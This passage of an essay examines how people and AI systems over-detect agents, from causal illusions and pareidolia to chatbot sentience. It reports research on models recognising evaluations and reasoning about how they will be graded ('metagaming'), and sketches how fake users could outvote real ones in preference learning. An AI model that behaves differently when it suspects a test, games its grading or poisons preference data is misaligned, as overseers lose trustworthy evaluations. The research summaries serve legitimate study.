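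Acting on a belief can also distort the evidence for it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, asked 200 people to play doctors treating an invented disease. Each saw 30 patients and chose whether to give each one a new drug. The drug was useless, because 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Vinas and colleagues told some participants that money for the drug was plentiful and others that it was tight. The first group used the drug more and rated it as more effective, and the difference in use seemed to account for the difference in belief. *Illusions of causality*, a review of such experiments, also reports that people believe more strongly in a useless cause when it is present 75% of the time than when it is present 25% of the time.

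For example, a doctor who treats 27 of the 30 patients will see about 19 recover, but has only three untreated patients to compare them with. There is a 22% chance that at most one of those three recovers, which would make the drug appear to double the recovery rate. If the doctor treats half the patients instead, the chance that at most a third of the untreated ones recover is only about 0.4%.

The participants weren't trying to please anybody, so the experiment doesn't show that imagined agents produce the same illusion. But someone who makes an offering before nearly every harvest is in the same position as the doctor who treats nearly every patient, because most good harvests will follow an offering.

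Fear can preserve a belief even when nothing appears to confirm it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. They gave it a "dogmatic prior", which makes it nearly certain that breaking some arbitrary rule leads to hell, meaning no reward ever again. As long as the learner obeys, a world with this hell looks exactly like one without it, so a learner that starts out 99% sure of hell stays 99% sure. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can expect at most 0.01 from breaking the rule, so it will obey for as long as it expects more than that from obeying. The theorem doesn't mention agents, but the hell could be a god's punishment for breaking the rule.

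### When testing helps

Exploration can correct a learner's dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which a learner picks an explanation at random, in proportion to how likely it currently thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that explanation were true. A learner that is 99% sure it will go to hell for breaking a rule would ignore the threat in about one draw in a hundred. If it then broke the rule and received any reward, it would know that the threat was false. But if the threat were real, the learner would lose everything, so exploration is a much better way to test lucky charms than threats of ruin.

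Some false beliefs survive even among people who are willing to experiment. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) take an example from the Code of Hammurabi, the ancient Babylonian laws. A man accused of a crime had to jump into the river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law seems to rest on the belief that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. Why didn't the Babylonians simply teach that lightning strikes criminals?

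*Superstition and Rational Learning* argues that young people would soon find out about the lightning, because a patient young person has good reason to commit a crime or two and see what happens. To find out about the river, someone would have to make a false accusation, which is possible only after a crime. If the law deters most crime, such chances are rare and the accuser would have little use for the knowledge afterwards, so nobody tries it and the belief lasts.

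The same should apply to imaginary agents. Belief in a spirit that punishes anyone who skips a sacrifice won't survive many sacrifices skipped without punishment, but belief in one that punishes anyone who lies about who skipped a sacrifice is much more likely to last, because people rarely have occasion to test it.

A test also has to be one that the agent explanation could fail. Believers in the god of suntan can explain away a failed gift, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that an excuse like this is always available. So before the test, the learner has to decide what the agent wants and how competent it is. In a further experiment, Vinas and colleagues found that telling people how to test a cause reduced the illusion in the conditions where it was usually strong. Offering up to £2 for an accurate answer had not helped.

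### Agency and experience

People often credit a false agent with feelings as well as goals. In 2007, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of characters that included a baby, a robot and God. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that the answers fell along two main dimensions, experience and agency. Experience covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency covers capacities such as self-control, memory and morality, so pursuing a goal, as a homing missile does, is not enough. People rated God high on agency and low on experience, and babies the other way round.

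In the same year, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published a theory of when people anthropomorphise, based on three factors. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge by default and correct it only if something better comes to mind. They also anthropomorphise more when they badly want to understand or predict something, such as a computer that keeps crashing, and when they lack company. The theory brings back two ideas that Guthrie had rejected, that people explain the unfamiliar by what they know of themselves and that anthropomorphism comforts them. The first two factors could also apply to a machine that doesn't get lonely.

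None of these factors depends on whether the thing has feelings, and evidence that it has goals doesn't settle whether it feels anything. A hungry mouse and a robot with a cheese sensor could be equally good at finding cheese and make the same moves. Once you know that the mouse is after cheese, knowing that its hunger feels unpleasant doesn't help you predict which way it will turn. Methods that detect agents by predicting their moves therefore can't distinguish the mouse from the robot.

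Goals can still be indirect evidence of feeling. In a meadow, nearly everything that searches for food is an animal with a nervous system, so searching for food is a good sign of hunger. That inference relies on a base rate, and it gets weaker as engineers build more machines that pursue goals. We can't infer feelings from goals alone, because any goal fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner. We could attribute misery to the tumbleweed just by changing how we explain its movement.

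### Minds in chatbots

Chatbots are the best-studied modern case of people attributing minds to machines. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a simple program that many users credited with understanding and empathy. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine lost his job after arguing that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could have good and bad experiences.

Like Lemoine, one in five US adults in 2023 believed that some AI systems were already sentient, according to a nationally representative survey by Anthis and colleagues. Belief in AI minds had risen significantly since 2021. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on creating it. These figures predate today's much more capable chatbots. They also concern AI in general, so they don't show how many people attribute feelings to the chatbot they use.

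How politely people treat a computer is a poor guide to what they believe about it. Anthis and colleagues describe research from the 1990s onwards in which people applied social rules, such as etiquette, to computers without necessarily believing that the computers had human characteristics. Someone who thanks a chatbot may be like the walker who runs from a rustle while thinking it was probably the wind.

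Language is an especially strong prompt to see a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in words that resemble human communication, as people see a face in a cloud. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long and sensible conversation was a person, so people default to what they know about other people. Freire and colleagues respond to Cappelen and Dever's argument that the impression of a mind soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with modern language models. In their response, they say that a lasting impression doesn't justify attributing a mind to the model, and that better performance may simply strengthen the illusion.

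That reply is convincing about feelings but less so about goals. A program trained on human writing learns to write about loneliness whether or not it is ever lonely, so its claim to be lonely is weak evidence that it is. But if a chatbot booking a trip finds one flight full and looks for another, supposing that it has a goal helps predict what it does, and in that sense its agency isn't an illusion.

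People seem to treat thought and feeling separately. Freire and colleagues describe work by Spatola and colleagues, who showed participants examples of people interacting with robots. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects have spirits, attributed more thought to the robots but not more emotion. Among Western participants, it was the reverse.

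### What the mistakes cost

A learner that believes in a false agent may spend resources on interests that don't exist. If it shares a budget equally among three people and one imaginary colleague, each person gets a quarter instead of a third. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a program may act on an unlikely goal if satisfying it would be valuable enough, so a learner's doubt about the agent doesn't necessarily protect people. Suppose a household robot thinks there is a 2% chance that the boiler wants to be polished, and that polishing would then be worth 1,000 points to the boiler. The expected value is 20 points, so the robot polishes the boiler before making a dinner worth 10 points to its owner. Nobody can correct the 1,000-point estimate, because the boiler has no preferences to check it against.

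A learner may also read accidents as attacks. Suppose a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable. The cut would look the same whether the crew was clumsy and harmless or skilled and hostile, so a learner that assumes the crew is competent will infer that it is hostile. If the learner retaliates, whatever the crew does next will look like confirmation. Retaliation also gives the crew a reason to become hostile, a risk that doesn't exist when the learner wrongly suspects something without a mind, such as the weather.

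People can also misplace blame. Anthis and colleagues cite the argument that machines can't be responsible for harm, and that blaming them distracts from the people who are. If a hospital's scheduling program loses a patient's appointment, saying "the computer decided" leaves out whoever bought the program, set it up and ignored the complaints. Even if the program was pursuing a goal, such as filling every slot, that doesn't make it the right one to blame.

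Bracanović (2026) argues in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* that experts also misplace moral concern. He suggests that AI ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems, partly because AI triggers their hyperactive agency detection. He concedes that he has no concrete data for this, and the experiments on walkers and voices give little support to the mechanism. He also uses "agency" for everything from pursuing goals to sentience and moral status. An AI system may pursue a goal even if it doesn't suffer, so his argument needs to distinguish the two.

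### Missing a mind that is there

Denying a real mind can be far worse than imagining a false one. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns didn't feel pain as adults do, and the babies couldn't tell them otherwise. Freire and colleagues note that Descartes considered the flexible use of language the only reliable outward sign of thought. If we used the same sign to test for feeling, a chatbot would pass but every baby and animal would fail.

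In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that some AI systems may realistically deserve moral concern in the near future. Many people regard sentience as the main or only basis for such concern. Some leading theories hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, and if one of them is right, a computer could in principle be conscious. Nobody has shown which theory is right, so confidence that no machine could feel anything seems unjustified. Long and colleagues don't claim that any current system is conscious. They ask AI companies to acknowledge the question, assess their systems and prepare policies.

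Overlooking real suffering in an AI system would be a more serious mistake because developers can run many copies of a program at once. If one copy suffered, many might. Companies that sell the labour of AI systems also have a financial reason not to look closely for suffering. If developers trained a system to deny that it feels anything, its denial is no better as evidence than its claim to be lonely.

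Long and colleagues also describe a route to moral status through agency. On some philosophical views, a being that sets and reflects on its own goals has interests that matter even if it feels nothing. If so, evidence of sophisticated agency could affect how we should treat a system even if it isn't evidence that the system feels anything. A thermostat or a cheese-seeking robot would still not have moral status on these views, because it doesn't set or reflect on its own goals.

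A society that over-attributed agency and gave rights to every persuasive program would neglect people as a result. But changing how readily a learner detects agents would be a bad way to prevent this, or to protect minds that people have overlooked, because a detector that looks for the skilled pursuit of goals will pick out a chess program long before it picks out a newborn baby.

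## What current AI systems over-attribute

If current AI systems over-detect agents, they absorbed that bias without anyone intending it. Researchers have tested whether image models detect faces in objects, whether models attribute intentions to moving shapes, and whether chatbots mistake ordinary users for examiners.

When a model wrongly reports an agent, the cause may be a bias toward agents, training data in which agents were nearly always present, or the wording of the question. A count of errors doesn't show which cause is responsible.

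### Faces in wood grain

Good face detectors in 2024 had the opposite fault, as they detected few of the illusory faces that people see. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) investigated why. They collected about 5,000 web photographs of objects that look like faces, removed any that showed real people or animals, and marked where each illusory face was. They then tested RetinaFace, a leading detector trained on photographs of people, on these images. One version scored 7.9% and another 2.8% on average precision, which rewards a detector for finding the marked faces and penalises it for reporting faces elsewhere.

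Hamilton and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training, and animal faces helped more than any blurring or distortion of human faces. The two versions scored 16.7% and 15.4% after training on animals, compared with 9.8% and 3.6% after the same amount of extra training on people. Training on illusory faces raised the scores to 33.9% and 27.1%. Hamilton and colleagues say that animal faces closed about half of the gap between training on people and training on illusory faces. That is true for the second version, but the figure for the first is only 29%.

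"Seeing Faces in Things" suggests that people see faces in objects partly because our ancestors had to spot animals as well as each other. Its experiment fits that idea, since training a face detector on animals made it better at finding illusory faces. But this doesn't show that the training simply made the detector readier to classify things as faces. Lowering the original detector's threshold would have had that effect, yet it still left the detector poor at finding illusory faces. Training on animals seems instead to have given it a broader representation of what a face looks like.

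Hamilton and colleagues also predicted that illusory faces would be most common in images of intermediate complexity, and they found such a peak in both people and detectors. A device that sees more agents as the evidence gets worse would not produce this peak. Some of the faces in the photographs may not be illusions, since annotators judged only 47% of them accidental. A detector that reports a face a designer put on a kettle has not obviously made a mistake.

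Vision-language models, which process both images and text, mistake these objects for human faces much more often than the face detector RetinaFace does. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed six models the same collection and asked them to classify each face as human (defined as "a human face"), animal, cartoon, alien or other. Of the 3,408 faces that annotators had labelled non-human, RetinaFace detected about 1%, while the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL labelled roughly half as human.

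To test whether the face was responsible, Chen and colleagues took 400 of these objects and made three controls for each: a piece of background from the same photograph, the object cut into tiles and shuffled, and a flat patch of the object's average colour. The table gives the percentage of each that the models labelled human.

| Model | Face-like object | Background | Shuffled object | Flat patch |
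|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the face. Qwen2-VL called every blank patch human. When Chen and colleagues dropped the categories and asked it to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person in all of them, such as "a person standing in a room with a white wall". It gave the same description when they sent no picture. Qwen2-VL's false alarms therefore aren't pareidolia, because they don't depend on the image.

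Much of the effect came from the wording of the question. When Chen and colleagues listed the five categories without defining them as kinds of face, LLaVA-1.5 called 11% of the objects human, and Qwen2-VL called 8.8% of the objects and none of the blank patches human. When they added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, LLaVA-1.5 called 96.2% of the objects and all of the blank patches human. The wider definition could justify some of the answers about objects, but not those about blank patches, which contain no pattern.

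The CLIP models went wrong for another reason. CLIP compares a picture with several short texts and returns the closest one, even if the match is poor. A shuffled picture doesn't look like "none of the above", so CLIP matches it to one of the face descriptions instead. When Chen and colleagues gave each category four texts and described "other" concretely, for example as a texture, both CLIP models stopped labeling blank patches as human. They still labeled about a fifth of the shuffled objects as human, but this was now a smaller share than for intact objects.

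Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining preference for "human" over "animal" or "cartoon" to training data. These models learned the word "face" from captions, where it nearly always means a person's face, and CLIP's text representation of "face" is closest to that of "human face". The one model that learned without captions, ViT-B/16, put three quarters of the objects in non-human categories. This base-rate explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not retrain a model on different captions to check it, as Hamilton and colleagues did with animal photographs.

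All six models are small and freely available, and the oldest dates from 2021. No one seems to have measured false-alarm rates with controls like these for the largest current models.

### Triangles that coax and mock

In a version of the 1944 film test, the largest models attributed too little intention to the moving shapes. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, described 12 silent clips of two moving triangles. In four clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In four more, one chases or follows the other, and in the last four they drift independently. Three other language models then scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles.

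The models averaged 2.31 on the clips about persuasion, mockery and deceit, ranging from 1.00 for Grok 4.3 to 3.08 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In an earlier study, typical adults averaged 4.3 and a group of autistic adults averaged 2.9.

The drifting triangles test for false alarms because the film-makers gave them no intentions. The models averaged 0.92 on these clips and typical adults averaged 0.5, a figure calculated from the differences Zhang and colleagues report between the two groups. The models therefore attributed slightly more intention than people did to these clips, but much less to the clips designed to show intention. People's scores for the two kinds of clip differed by 3.8 points, and the models' by only 1.4. A general agent bias would have raised the models' scores on both kinds, so the problem was mainly that they were less sensitive to the difference between them.

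Part of that trouble may come from how the models saw the films. Zhang and colleagues gave them a grid of 16 stills from each clip, or about one every 1.25 seconds for a 20-second clip. Heider and Simmel's viewers needed the exact moment of contact to see a blow, and stills so far apart would usually miss it. Numbering the stills also mattered. With numbers, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the social clips, less to the chases and the least to the drifting, but none did without them.

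Zhang and colleagues then showed four of the models the stills in reverse order. Reversing a film changes who seems to strike whom, so a description based on the events should change and fit the original story less well. The scores for intention and for fit hardly changed. These models seem to have reacted to the general look of the clips rather than to who did what to whom.

One result does resemble hyperactive agency detection, because the models saw more intention in aimless triangles when they had less evidence. When the same four models saw a single still from each clip, they attributed less intention to the social triangles (1.96, down from 2.65) but more to the drifting ones (1.48, up from 0.98). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drawing's triangles and enclosure prompt the models to describe mental states. That could be a base-rate effect, since a picture of two triangles beside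 a box is likely to come from a film in which the triangles act with intention. The increase is only weak evidence, because there were four drifting clips and one attempt at each.

The comparison with people is also less precise than the decimal scores make it look, because human raters scored the adults' descriptions while language models scored the descriptions written by models. Zhang and colleagues checked the language-model scorers against 14 published examples, but not against human ratings of the new descriptions.

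In a second task from the same study, models often identified what an agent could see but failed to use that information. Each model viewed three blocks on a table, with a partition hiding one of them from a "director" on the far side. The nine models were right 71% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see, but only 12% of the time when asked which block to move after an instruction such as "move the largest one". On 78% of trials, they chose the block the director couldn't see. Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 scenes right. Six of the models that did badly could pick out the largest or smallest block almost every time when nothing hid it from the director, so the failures weren't due to poor vision.

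Tests with triangles and blocks don't measure how a model judges an accident. A model that misses mockery between triangles might still infer malice from a written report of an anchor cutting a cable, because people write about sabotage more readily than about clumsiness. To measure that, researchers would need written cases of sabotage and accidents, which Zhang and colleagues didn't include, and people's answers to the same cases for comparison.

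### Mistaking a user for an examiner

Developers test models before releasing them, and models often notice they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". The model was right, but the same reply to somebody who really wanted help would be a false alarm.

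Even then, the model's error would be about what an agent wants. An ordinary request usually does come from an agent, whereas someone who mistakes the wind for a lion detects an agent that isn't there. The model would mistake a person with a real tax problem for someone who had made one up to test it.

The usual way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model finished transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and ask which is which. Needham and colleagues established this method in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was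 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of a model using tools to carry out a task.

Like d′, this score measures sensitivity and leaves out response bias. A model could call every real conversation a test and still score 1, as long as it rated the actual tests as even more likely to be tests. Li and colleagues chose the score for this reason. A question that mentions evaluation may bias a model towards answering "test", but if the bias is equally strong for every transcript, the ranking stays the same.

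They repeated the exercise with 12 models, most of them newer, on 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For each of the three companies whose models they could compare over time, the newest model scored highest.

The false-alarm rate depends only on how the models judged real transcripts. In one experiment, six models judged real coding sessions that people had donated, about 50 for each pairing of judging model and coding model. They answered "test" about half the time, which would be a very high false-alarm rate if it were representative of how models see their users.

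Li and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. The verdicts depended partly on which model had written the assistant's side of the conversation. Sessions in which Claude Opus 4.5 had done the coding looked more real to every judge than sessions from GPT or Gemini models. To find out why, they cut sessions down to the user's first message and the first reply. With the original replies from GPT-5.4, the judges answered "test" 72% of the time. When each judge wrote its own reply to the same messages, the figure fell to 41%. Since the user messages were identical, the difference must have come from the prose of the replies.

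The wording of the question mattered as much. GPT-5.4 was asked about transcripts from SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tests. It nearly always answered that they came from a benchmark when the alternative was real use. But when asked whether the motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model, it nearly always chose the practical task. Both answers make some sense, because the programming problems came from real software, but a researcher who asked only the second question would have concluded that GPT-5.4 can't recognise SWE-bench as a test.

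### What happens in real use

OpenAI has a much better sample of real use than outside researchers do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge about 300,000 de-identified ChatGPT conversations with that model. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. It correctly classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six kinds of actual test.

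For the test that GPT-5.2 detected least often, those rates give a d′ of about 3.9 and a c of about −0.34. GPT-5.2 therefore separated these tests from ordinary conversations extremely well, with a slight bias towards "test". Several differences probably explain the gap between its 5% and the 50% in Li and colleagues' experiment. The ChatGPT sample left out coding sessions, which look more like benchmark tasks, and the two studies used different models and questions.

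Even if a model mistook only 5% of real conversations for tests, most of its suspicions would be wrong, because few of a released model's conversations are tests. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, then out of 100,000 conversations GPT-5.2 would correctly flag about 99 tests and wrongly flag about 5,375 real conversations, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

People don't normally ask a chatbot whether they are testing it, so how often it raises the idea unprompted is more informative. Williams and colleagues used another copy of GPT-5.2 to search the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. They found that the model suspected an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 26.8% of tests designed to tempt a model into scheming and 1.2% of tests of whether it cheats at tasks.

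Unprompted suspicion is rarer than prompted suspicion but much better evidence of a test. It was about 1,500 times as common on the scheming tests as in real use. If one conversation in 1,000 were such a test, a model that became suspicious without prompting would be right about 60% of the time. Asking models the question made them report suspicion far more often, much as telling people that they might find faces in pure noise makes them find some.

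Some of the false alarms were partly correct. Williams and colleagues looked at the real conversations that GPT-5.2 had labeled as tests when asked, and found that they largely involved people informally trying out the model or students wanting help with assignments. The people trying out the model really were testing it, and the students had pasted in questions written to test students rather than GPT-5.2.

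Another result suggests that GPT-5.2 recognises tests by their appearance and has no other way of detecting that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues also cut real conversations short and had the model write a new next reply. These replies went only to researchers, which makes each one a test. GPT-5.2 called 5.12% of them tests, slightly less than the 5.38% for real use, and its sensitivity fell from nearly 4 to about zero. In the earlier tests, its reasoning had relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, and those signs were no more common than usual in these conversations.

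That fits a base-rate explanation. In the later stages of training, a model does one scored task after another, so it is nearly always right to assume that somebody is grading its work. A model that carried this expectation into ordinary use would assume there was a grader even when there wasn't one.

Some evidence suggests that training makes models more likely to suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that a model showed awareness of evaluation in 2% of cases early in a training run and 20.6% late in the same run. Li and colleagues cite a similar rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20% to 80%. But the talk's examples come from test scenarios, where suspicion is correct. Training may have made these models better at recognising tests or more likely to suspect one anywhere. Finding out which would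 require counting how often they suspect a test in real use, both early and late in training.

Suspecting a test might also serve a purpose. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi discusses the possibility that this suspicion is part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. A request for help with a crime may look staged even when it is real. If so, the model would also suspect a test when dealing with real criminals, and refusing them would still be right. thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be hard to check.

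Developers now report related behaviour when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded, and warns readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the findings on evaluation awareness. For GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues found metagaming in 0.12% of real conversations, 29% of SWE-bench runs and 76% of tests for cheating.

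Tests alone can't give a false-alarm rate, because a model that suspects a tester during a test is right. The GPT-5.2 figures come from running the same monitor on both tests and real conversations. The real conversations were ordinary chats with one model, which is several releases behind GPT-6 Astra. The figures also exclude any suspicion the model didn't write down, and Li and colleagues list measuring unprompted awareness as an open problem.

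## How false signs of agency can steer a learner

Nobody was trying to trick GPT-5.2 into seeing tests that weren't there. But someone who knows which signs a learner treats as evidence of an agent can produce those signs on purpose. Farmers do this with scarecrows. Crows avoid people, and an upright shape in a coat is usually a person, so they take a coat on a pole for someone who means them harm and feed elsewhere.

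A false sign of agency can steer a learner in four steps. The learner relies on a cue that is easy to check, someone produces the cue without the agent, the learner infers that an agent is present and has a goal, and the learner changes its behavior. Whoever produces the cue is real, unlike the hypothetical agents that some writers think could also influence a learner. A manipulator can also leave the evidence alone and change what the learner expects, as researchers did when they told people how many walkers to look for.

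### Eyes on wings and cattle

Many moths and butterflies have eyespots, which are dark circles with lighter rings around them. The traditional explanation is that birds mistake them for the eyes of a predator. The main rival explanation is that birds shy away from any bold, unfamiliar pattern.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of eyespot anti-predator mechanisms* (Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues, 2024) combined 33 studies of how birds respond to real and artificial prey. Eyespots made prey 24% more successful at avoiding attack, and other bold patterns made them 17% more successful, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .57). Larger patterns worked better. Adding more spots, if anything, reduced the effect, even though real eyes come in pairs.

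Mizuno and colleagues conclude that a pattern's boldness matters more than its resemblance to an eye. One weakness is that 71% of their "non-eyespot" patterns were circles, which a bird might also take for eyes. But in field experiments by Stevens and colleagues, described in *Eyespots in Automeris Moths Mimic Sympatric Owl Species* (2026), bars protected artificial prey as well as spots did when the contrast was the same. That paper nevertheless argues for mimicry in one group of moths. Mizuno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which great tits avoided a butterfly's eyespots as strongly as real owl eyes, and more strongly than equally contrasting circles that looked less like eyes.

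Painted eyes also seem to protect cattle from lions. Radford, McNutt and colleagues painted eyes on the rumps of some cattle in 14 herds in Botswana, painted crosses on others and left the rest unmarked (*Artificial eyespots on cattle reduce predation by large carnivores*, 2020). Over four years, lions and leopards killed none of the 683 cattle with eyes, 4 of the 543 with crosses and 15 of the 835 unmarked ones. Tracking collars showed that the three groups wandered about equally far and spent similar shares of their nights outside the enclosure.

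The evidence that painted eyes work better than painted crosses is weaker. Radford and colleagues used crosses only in the last two years of the study, when predators killed none of 560 cattle with painted eyes, 4 of 543 with crosses and 8 of 608 unmarked. If eyes and crosses protected cattle equally well, all four kills would still fall among the cattle with crosses about one time in 17.

Painted eyes might deter lions because lions hunt by ambush and may give up when they think their prey has seen them. The cow is a real agent, so on this explanation the paint fakes only its attention. Every herd also contained unmarked animals that a lion could attack instead. Radford and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether painting a whole herd would work.

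### Eyes on a coffee-room wall

Pictures of eyes may also make people more honest. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (2006), Bateson, Nettle and Roberts studied a university coffee room where 48 people paid for drinks through an honesty box. For ten weeks, the price notice carried a picture of eyes one week and flowers the next. People paid 2.76 times as much per litre of milk used in the weeks with eyes, about 42p compared with 15p. None of them reported knowing what the pictures were for.

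Later studies of generosity mostly failed to find such an effect. Stefanie Northover, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes two meta-analyses she and her colleagues did. One looked at how much people gave, with 2,732 participants, and the other at whether they gave anything, with 19,512. Neither found a significant effect. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* also reports finding no effect, in an experiment with 355 people. But those participants were no more generous even when they felt that somebody really was watching them, so the experiment was a poor test of whether a picture of an observer would make people more generous.

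Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, replies that these studies don't test the coffee-room result. People in a laboratory know that a researcher is watching and already behave well, so adding a picture makes little difference. He expects an effect only where people don't know they are in an experiment, few others are around and most people aren't paying. He knows of no direct attempt to repeat the coffee-room study, but he cites similar field experiments that found an effect, including one on charitable giving in a Japanese tavern.

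He is right that failing to find an effect in a laboratory is weak evidence about a coffee room. But the conditions he lists are not well established. Northover points out that one study found an effect only when few people were nearby, while another, which Nettle co-wrote, found it only when many were.

The effect on bad behaviour looks more consistent. Fox (2018), in *Does Technological Surveillance Change Behavior?*, combined 14 experiments and found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 32%. The published version, with 15 experiments, found a 35% reduction. A reduction of that size is easier to believe than a near tripling of payments, which was based on ten weekly totals from one room.

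Presumably nobody in the coffee room believed that photocopied eyes could see them. Bateson and colleagues suggest that the eyes influenced people automatically and unconsciously. If so, a planted sign of agency can change what people do without changing what they would say they believe, and a researcher who only asked whether anyone was watching would miss the effect.

### Darts that seem to hunt

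Shapes can seem to threaten people just by pointing at them. *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2014) describes experiments on this by Gao and colleagues. In one, people used a mouse to steer a green disc away from a white disc that was chasing it, while ignoring seven darts on the screen. The white disc caught the green one more often when the darts pointed at the green disc than when they pointed at right angles to it. In another, people who had to avoid touching randomly moving shapes spent more time in the parts of the screen where the shapes pointed sideways. Gao and colleagues called this the wolfpack effect.

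Šimkovic and Träuble offer a simpler explanation for why people avoided the darts. In the original experiments, each dart turned about the notch in its tail. People see the middle of a dart as nearer its nose than it is, so a dart that turns to point at them also seems to come closer. Šimkovic and Träuble tested 41 students and found that the avoidance disappeared when the darts turned about their perceived middle. People may therefore have avoided darts that looked too close, without feeling hunted. This explanation fits less well with the experiment in which people had to ignore the darts, because touching a dart there had no penalty.

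Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, found that people rated shapes as more alive when the position of the shapes' eyes suggested which way they were heading, but the eyes didn't help people detect a chase.

### An invented flatmate

It is hard to tell whether a planted sign affects birds, lions and people because it suggests an agent or because it is strange, bold or close. In a program that uses Bayes' rule, you can see exactly how the sign works.

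Suppose an assistant program runs a shared house. In any month, the odds that a new flatmate has moved in are 1 to 9. New flatmates put their names in the house calendar 90% of the time, and a stray name appears in only 1% of the other months. A new name is 90 times as likely if there is a new flatmate, so when one appears, the assistant should be 91% sure that someone has moved in. Now suppose that Tom, who lives there, learns to plant names, so that one appears in 11% of the months when nobody has moved in. A new name is then only about eight times as likely if there is a new flatmate, and the assistant should be 48% sure, but it will still be 91% sure if it keeps using the 1% rate.

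A learner can correct for false signs if it keeps checking how reliable a cue is. Mizuno and colleagues cite studies in which birds got used to eyespots after seeing them repeatedly. A manipulator therefore does best by using a false sign rarely. Radford and colleagues advise farmers to paint eyespots on cattle only when attacks are frequent, so that predators don't get used to them.

Tom can gain a lot by inventing a flatmate. If four flatmates share 20 hours of the assistant's time equally each week, each gets five. If Tom convinces the assistant that there is a fifth and makes requests in that name, he gets eight hours and the others get four each.

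An invented flatmate is also harder to expose than a weather god. Gifts to the god of suntan don't bring sunshine, but Tom can send the assistant a thank-you note from the flatmate. The test that Kenton and colleagues propose would correctly detect an agent, because whoever writes the messages adapts them to their consequences, but it wouldn't reveal that the writer is Tom. He can also pass Dobrev's friend-or-foe check by making the flatmate helpful. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal anyone's goals, so the assistant has to rely partly on what the flatmate says it wants, which Tom also writes.

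Conversation used to be one of the hardest signs of agency to fake, but a manipulator can now use a language model to produce it for as many invented people as they want. Reinecke and colleagues report that infants rely on conversation more than on whether something looks like a familiar agent or moves by itself.

### Outvoting real people

Inventing many people is useful to anyone who wants to influence a system that learns from what its users prefer. Suppose 100 people compare short and long answers from a chatbot, and 60 prefer the short ones. Under the preference-learning formula, the score for short answers is higher by

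ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41

Someone who wants long answers then adds 50 fake users who all choose them. The count becomes 60 to 90, and the difference becomes

ln(60/90) ≈ −0.41

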